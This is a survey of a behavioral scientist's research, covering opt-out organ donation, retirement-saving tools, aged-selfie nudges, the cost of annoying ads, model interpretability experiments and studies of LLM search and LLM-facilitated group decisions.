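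The rate of living donors, who usually give a kidney, fell by a statistically significant 4.59 per million, or 29 percent. Güntürkün and colleagues think people become less willing to donate while alive because they assume the new law has solved the shortage. In their survey, Austrians, who live under an opt-out law, were less willing than Germans to give an organ to a friend or a stranger, but equally willing to give one to close family. An earlier study of data from 2000 to 2012, *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, also linked opt-out laws to fewer living donors. Its results were more favorable to the laws overall, because it linked them to more deceased donors and more kidney and liver transplants in total.

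The most recent evidence comes from England and the Netherlands, which both switched to opt-out systems in 2020. The Dutch government asked every adult to register a decision and recorded those who didn't answer as having no objection. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) report in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* that 34 percent of adults were registered as "yes" in January 2026, 24 percent as "no objection" and 31 percent as "no", while 11 percent had left the decision to someone else. The first two groups add up to 58 percent, about twice the Dutch consent rate in the 2003 paper.

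But the new system also led many people to refuse. Among intensive care patients who could have become donors and whose registration staff had checked, the share registered as "no" rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2025. When a patient was registered as having no objection, the family refused more than half the time. The share of all potential donors with final consent went from 33.8 percent before the law to 35.8 percent after it, which was not a statistically significant change. (The paper's comparison table swaps these two figures, as its yearly counts show.) The Netherlands reached a record 360 deceased donors in 2024, but Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the rise to donation after euthanasia and better ways of preserving organs.

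In England, families agreed to donation in 69 percent of cases in 2020 and 57 percent in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,043 in 2020 and had recovered only to 1,207 by 2025. The pandemic began just before the law took effect, and public opinion of the health service worsened afterwards, so the law may not have caused these declines.

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) seems to have been right that defaults strongly affect who counts as a donor on paper. Its answer to the question in its title now looks too optimistic, largely because many families still have a say in donation after a death. A 2019 review of the evidence, *Does changing defaults save lives?*, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospital services that donation depends on.

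### The Distribution Builder

Defaults can help people who would otherwise save nothing, but savers also have to decide how much risk to take. Employers usually ask them to do this by choosing funds. In *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008) calculated that a plan with ten funds allows more than 160 million choices. They also cited a study in which most university employees spent less than an hour deciding. They proposed letting people choose the range of retirement incomes they would accept instead.

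The tool for this, the Distribution Builder, grew out of Goldstein's 1998 visit to Stanford. Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe (2000) presented it in *The Distribution Builder* as a way to learn about investors' preferences. In the 2008 version, the investor drags 100 markers onto rows that represent retirement incomes from 0 to 200 percent of pre-retirement income. One marker represents the investor, but the investor can't tell which. Putting ten markers on the 50 percent row therefore means accepting a 10 percent chance of living on half one's former income. At the end, 99 markers disappear one by one, and the row of the last marker is the investor's simulated income.

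A budget keeps people from putting every marker at the top. The program calculates what each arrangement would cost in financial markets and accepts only those that use 99 to 100 percent of the budget. The full budget is just enough to put all 100 markers on the 75 percent row, which gives a guaranteed income. An investor who wants a chance of a higher income has to accept some risk of a lower one. In one example from Goldstein and colleagues, putting 11 markers below 75 percent allows the investor to put 70 above it.

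The arrangement reveals the investor's attitude to risk because the markers have different prices. If oᵢ is the income at marker i and sᵢ is its price, the budget B requires

o₁s₁ + o₂s₂ + … + o₁₀₀s₁₀₀ = B.

The lowest markers always have the highest prices. An investor who has found their best arrangement can't gain by moving a little money from one marker to another, so the benefit of a little more income at each marker must be proportional to its price. In a standard model of risk preference, constant relative risk aversion, that benefit is o^(−α), where a larger α means more caution. This gives

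ln sᵢ = ln K − α ln oᵢ,

where K is a constant. Plotting log price against log income should therefore give a straight line with slope −α. Suppose one marker costs four times as much as another. An investor with α = 2 would put the cheaper marker at twice the income of the expensive one, and a more cautious investor with α = 4 would put it only 1.4 times as high.

If the points are far from a straight line, the standard model doesn't fit that person. A loss-averse person, for instance, might care especially about not falling below 75 percent. This matters because common advice, such as keeping a fixed mix of stocks and safe assets, assumes the model fits. Goldstein and colleagues used the tool with working adults to estimate both risk aversion and loss aversion. A cluster of markers at 75 percent is hard to interpret because the program highlighted that row, participants had heard it was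 a typical goal, and it was also the risk-free choice.

### Portraits of an older self

People may also save too little because they feel no connection to their future selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people can regard their future selves almost as they regard other people. If so, saving for retirement is like giving money to a stranger. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield, Goldstein, Sharpe and colleagues tested whether people would save more after seeing images of themselves as old.

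In the first study, students wearing virtual reality headsets looked into a virtual mirror and saw their own face either as it was or as it might look at 70. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among a gift, a retirement fund, a fun occasion and a checking account. The second study showed everyone an old face, either their own or another person's, to check that the effect didn't come just from thinking about old age. The last two studies took place online, where people used a slider to choose how much of their pay to save while looking at a picture of themselves.

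| Study | People analyzed | Choice | Saw their older self | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Amount of an imaginary $1,000 put into retirement | $172 | $80 | 0.035 (one-tailed) |
| 2 | 21 | Combined score on three tasks about money now or later | Higher | Lower | 0.056 |
| 3a | 40 | Share of pay saved | 6.76% | 5.20% | 0.023 |
| 3b | 38 | Share of pay saved | 6.17% | 4.41% | 0.029 |

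In study 3a, the older face smiled more as people saved more, while the present-day face smiled more as they saved less. Participants could simply have moved the slider toward the smile. Study 3b removed this problem by keeping every face neutral, and the difference was about the same.

All four results are in the same direction, but the groups were tiny. The first result would have a p-value of about 0.07 on an ordinary two-tailed test, and the second result's p-value was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The choices were also hypothetical, except in one task in the second study, where the researchers paid each participant a third of the amount in one randomly selected choice.

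Goldstein and Hershfield later helped test the idea with real savings. In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund into two groups. For a month in 2018, one group received invitations to take a selfie and see an aged version of it, with a link to contribute. The other group received ordinary reminders to save. In the first group, 45 percent visited the selfie page and 28 percent took a picture.

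During that month, 412 people in the selfie group (1.7 percent) and 355 in the other group (1.5 percent) made a one-time contribution, so the selfie group had 16 percent more contributors. Before the study, Robalino and colleagues had registered two main outcomes, signing up for regular deposits and making a voluntary contribution of any kind, and neither changed significantly. They added one-time contributions as an outcome later. A simple comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after adjusting for three outcomes.

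Robalino and colleagues estimated that a national version could produce 470 pesos in savings for every peso spent. The estimate seems fragile because it scales up a difference in total savings that came from a few hundred contributors. It also leaves out the cost of the text messages that accounted for 40 percent of first visits to the selfie page. The experiment also can't show that people felt closer to their future selves, since the selfies may just have made them pay more attention to saving.

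### The limits of nudges

Opt-out laws and aged selfies are both nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose differently. Goldstein's CV lists two papers on the limits of nudges, both with Barnabas Szaszi as first author. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, whose authors include the statistician Andrew Gelman, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The second paper, with Dilip Soman and Susan Michie, appeared in *Nature Reviews Psychology* in 2025 and concerns generalizability, or whether an effect found in one setting will hold in others.

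Goldstein's own studies support this caution. The European comparison involved real laws and donors, but nobody assigned the laws at random, so other differences between the countries may explain the results. The online donor question and the portrait experiments used random assignment, but most participants had nothing at stake. The Mexican study combined random assignment with real money, but any effect on the outcomes chosen in advance was too small to detect, even with almost 49,000 people.

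## Online experiments, from advertising to people using AI

At Yahoo and then Microsoft, Goldstein recruited hundreds and later thousands of participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. An experiment there can be a real job in which people earn more if they continue and can leave when they like. Their choices therefore affect their pay and time, unlike the imaginary choices in the first portrait studies.

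At both companies, he also worked with economists and computer scientists. He wrote a series of papers on online advertising with the economist Preston McAfee and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. One of them, on selling ads by how long they stay on screen, won a best paper award in 2012. He and Duncan Watts studied how things spread online and, later, political polarization. He worked with Jake Hofman on making numbers and scientific results easier to understand, and with David Rothschild on how people understand probabilities.

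### The cost of annoying ads

A website earns money from ads but may lose visitors if the ads are irritating. The owner knows how much the ads bring in, but not how much the lost visits cost. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (2013), found a way to estimate that cost in money.

Goldstein and his colleagues first had to find out which ads people disliked. They made a still version of each of 72 animated ads, using its final frame. Mechanical Turk workers then rated 36 ads each for annoyance and were randomly shown either the moving or the still version. Of the 144 ads, the 21 most annoying were all animated and the 24 least annoying were all still. Both versions advertised the same product in the same style, so the movement itself was a cause of the annoyance. People also complained about ugly designs, apparent scams and pictures that made no sense, such as a dancing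 wizard in an ad for online classes.

The main experiment used the ten most annoying ads as "bad ads" and the ten least annoying as "good ads". Another 1,223 workers took what looked like an ordinary job, sorting emails into spam, personal, work and e-commerce. The emails came from a public archive of messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Everyone received 25 cents, plus a bonus of one, two or three cents for every five emails, and could stop at any point up to 1,000 emails. The researchers randomly assigned each person a bonus rate and either two bad ads, two good ads or blank space beside the emails.

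On average people viewed 61 emails, though half of them viewed 25 or fewer. Because pay varied as well as the ads, Goldstein and colleagues could convert the effect of the ads into money:

1. Raising the pay by 0.2 cents per email led people to view about 16.58 more emails.
2. Removing the bad ads led them to view about 12.68 more.
3. Removing the bad ads therefore had the same effect as a raise of 0.2 × 12.68/16.58 = 0.153 cents per email, or $1.53 per thousand.

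Economists call this a compensating differential, the extra pay that makes up for a worse job. By the same method, replacing bad ads with good ones was worth $1.15 per thousand views. Showing good ads instead of no ads cost 38 cents per thousand views, but the difference in emails viewed was not statistically significant. People who saw bad ads were also two to three percentage points less accurate at sorting emails.

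These price estimates are rough. People viewed about 25 percent more emails with no ads than with bad ones, but the range of error is about 2 to 50 percent, and the difference between bad and good ads was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Mechanical Turk workers can also switch tasks in seconds, while changing email providers takes much more effort, so a real email service would probably lose fewer users over its ads.

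Goldstein and colleagues advised websites to charge a substantial premium for annoying ads, and suggested letting users replace an ad they dislike, so that advertisers whose ads people often close would pay more. They also modeled how a site's share of the market, x, changes over time:

x′ = λ(u − u*)x(1 − x)

Here u is the site's value to a visitor minus the annoyance of its ads, u* is the value of rival sites, and λ is how quickly people switch. In this model, the owner of a new site does best by starting with good content and few ads, then letting both get worse as the site grows. The owner of an established site starts with more ads and worse content, and loses visitors quickly. If people switch slowly enough, the owner makes more money by letting the site die than by improving it. The experiments did not test these predictions.

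*The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements* (2014), a longer version by Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, reports three studies and focuses more on how ads affect users' thinking.

### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model's advice when they can see how the model works, in four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. Goldstein and Hofman were co-authors, and the final version appeared in 2021 at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers.

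The model was a simple formula for predicting apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side, not an AI system like those people use today. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

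In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. They would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people, dividing the prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country, and got the same results.

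In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. This let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measure how far the model changed their minds, using a standard formula called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two-fact formula again had no meaningful advantage over the eight-fact black box. However, people who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

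The last experiment supported this explanation. When a message pointed out the apartments with strange layouts, seeing the formula no longer made people noticeably worse at correcting its mistakes. The formula had probably distracted them from the apartment itself.

The participants were not real estate experts and received a flat fee regardless of how well they did, so professionals might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that people may understand simple scoring rules, like those Goldstein helped design for judges and doctors, without following them more closely or noticing when they don't apply. The results are harder to apply to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to answer questions and hold conversations, because LLMs have no short formula to show people.

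### Searching with an LLM

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild, Goldstein and Hofman compared an LLM with an ordinary search engine. They ran the experiments in spring 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 because they could not connect their website to a commercial LLM search tool such as Bing Chat.

Ninety Mechanical Turk workers imagined running a city delivery service and chose between SUVs, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. Each worker compared five pairs, using either GPT-3.5 or a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The researchers chose the last pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats down.

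| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the hard pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

GPT-3.5 halved the time people needed, with no significant difference in accuracy on the easy pairs. On the hard pair, 30 of the 51 GPT-3.5 users asked only one question, and 23 of those 30 accepted a wrong answer. All 11 people who asked four or more questions chose correctly, probably because many of them asked for one measurement at a time. The two groups rated their tools as similarly reliable, so the GPT-3.5 users seem not to have noticed the errors. The researchers picked the hard pair to make the model fail, so the 47 percent accuracy on it is not a general rate for LLM search.

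A second experiment, with 120 people, tested a color warning. The researchers used the older GPT-3, which gave a probability for each word or number it produced, and colored a measurement red if its probability was 50 percent or lower. On the hard pair, 26 percent of people chose correctly with no coloring, 53 percent with red warnings, and 58 percent when green also marked the more probable numbers. Most people who saw the colors asked at least one more question.

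The researchers made these warnings useful by giving GPT-3 the true measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair. Anyone who asked again was therefore likely to get the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that people act on accurate warnings, but not that an LLM can produce them.

The results first appeared in July 2023 in the preprint *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). When the CHI paper came out in April 2025, the models were already two years out of date. An LLM of late 2026 that can look up the manufacturer's figures would probably get the Toyota right, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current tools. People's willingness to accept a single confident answer seems more likely to last, because it depends less on the model. People might check less as errors become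 rarer, but neither experiment varied how often the model was wrong.

### An LLM in the group chat

A group can make a bad decision even when its members together know enough to make a good one. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), Alsobay, Rothschild, Hofman and Goldstein tested whether an LLM could help by running the discussion. The paper appeared at CSCW, a conference on computers and group work.

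They used a hidden profile task, in which each person's facts favor the wrong option and only the group's combined facts reveal the right one. In the experiment, 281 groups of five people chatted online for ten minutes and chose one of three invented cities to host an event like the Olympics. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6 across all the facts, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts that any one member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

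Some groups had no help, and others saw a message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. In a third set, a sixth participant acted as facilitator. In the rest, the facilitator was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when anyone addressed it. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities. Including the human facilitators, 1,475 people took part.

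Groups with GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and also more than groups with a human facilitator or the message. GPT-4o often called on quiet members, and everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of the groups with no help. But only 23 percent of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of groups with no help, 30 percent with a human facilitator and 21 percent with the message. These differences were not statistically significant.

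Missing facts were only part of the problem. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the points for the facts they mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen Eldoron. Facts about Myloria were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the other cities, perhaps because everyone had preferred Myloria at the start.

Another team got a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Without help, all three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of groups. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5, they did so in 56.5 percent, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

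After each new message, GPT-5 judged whether to step in. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another option if the group was agreeing too quickly. It scored each possible action from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and acted only if the best one scored above 70. GPT-4o had kept track of pros and cons and encouraged people to share, but its instructions didn't include challenging an early favorite.

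| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Best option | Most good facts minus bad ones, by the researchers' scoring | Most "exceptional" ratings, a rule the participants knew |
| Members' starting information | Favored the same wrong city | Favored different candidates |
| Reward for a correct choice | None | $1.50 each if all three agreed |
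| When the LLM wrote | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Correct without and with the LLM | 31% and 23% (not significant) | 32.6% and 56.5% |

Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator's design may explain the improvement. It may well have helped, but their task also made it easier for an LLM to help. Members who start out favoring different candidates have a reason to share what they know, and these participants knew how to identify the right answer and would earn more for finding it. Groups with GPT-5 were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better use of the facts. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model, but the GPT-4o result is clearly not good evidence that LLMs of late 2026 can't help groups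 decide.

### Published views on AI

Goldstein's clearest statement of what he wants from AI is in the slides for a September 2023 talk, *LLM-Enabled Search* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2023). He wants it to help people make better decisions, reason about information, get more done and improve their own abilities. The slides describe a "first mile", in which a person has to convey to the AI what they want, and a "last mile", in which the person has to understand the AI's response. The red warnings in the search experiment are an attempt to improve the last mile.

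The slides also contain an analogy with sport that Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild published in *Harvard Business Review* the same year. It sorts uses of AI by their long-term effect on a person's abilities. Some uses give a temporary boost but leave people less skilled, as when someone who relies on a spellchecker forgets how to spell. Others, such as reformatting data, save time and have no long-term effect, and a third group has lasting effects.

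Several of Goldstein's recent studies examine such lasting effects in education. He lists papers on LLMs in math teaching and on AI and note-taking in secondary schools, and a working paper, led by Benjamin Lira, whose title states that AI assistance "can enhance rather than hinder skill development".

Goldstein also co-wrote "The Agentic Economy", a four-page article in *Communications of the ACM* (2026) on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on people's behalf) and their place in the economy. His nine co-authors include Rothschild, who is the first author, and the economists Markus Mobius and Nicole Immorlica. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* article, Cleotilde Gonzalez, Goldstein and six others proposed a "complementarity framework" for teams of people and AI.

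Complementarity usually means that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. The apartment experiments did not find this. On ordinary apartments, people with the model were more accurate than people without it, but less accurate than the model alone. On a real apartment with an unusual layout, people with the model were more accurate than the model alone, but less accurate than people who had never seen the model.

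None of the article titles in Goldstein's CV mentions AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI or AI regulation, but that is not evidence of his views on them.
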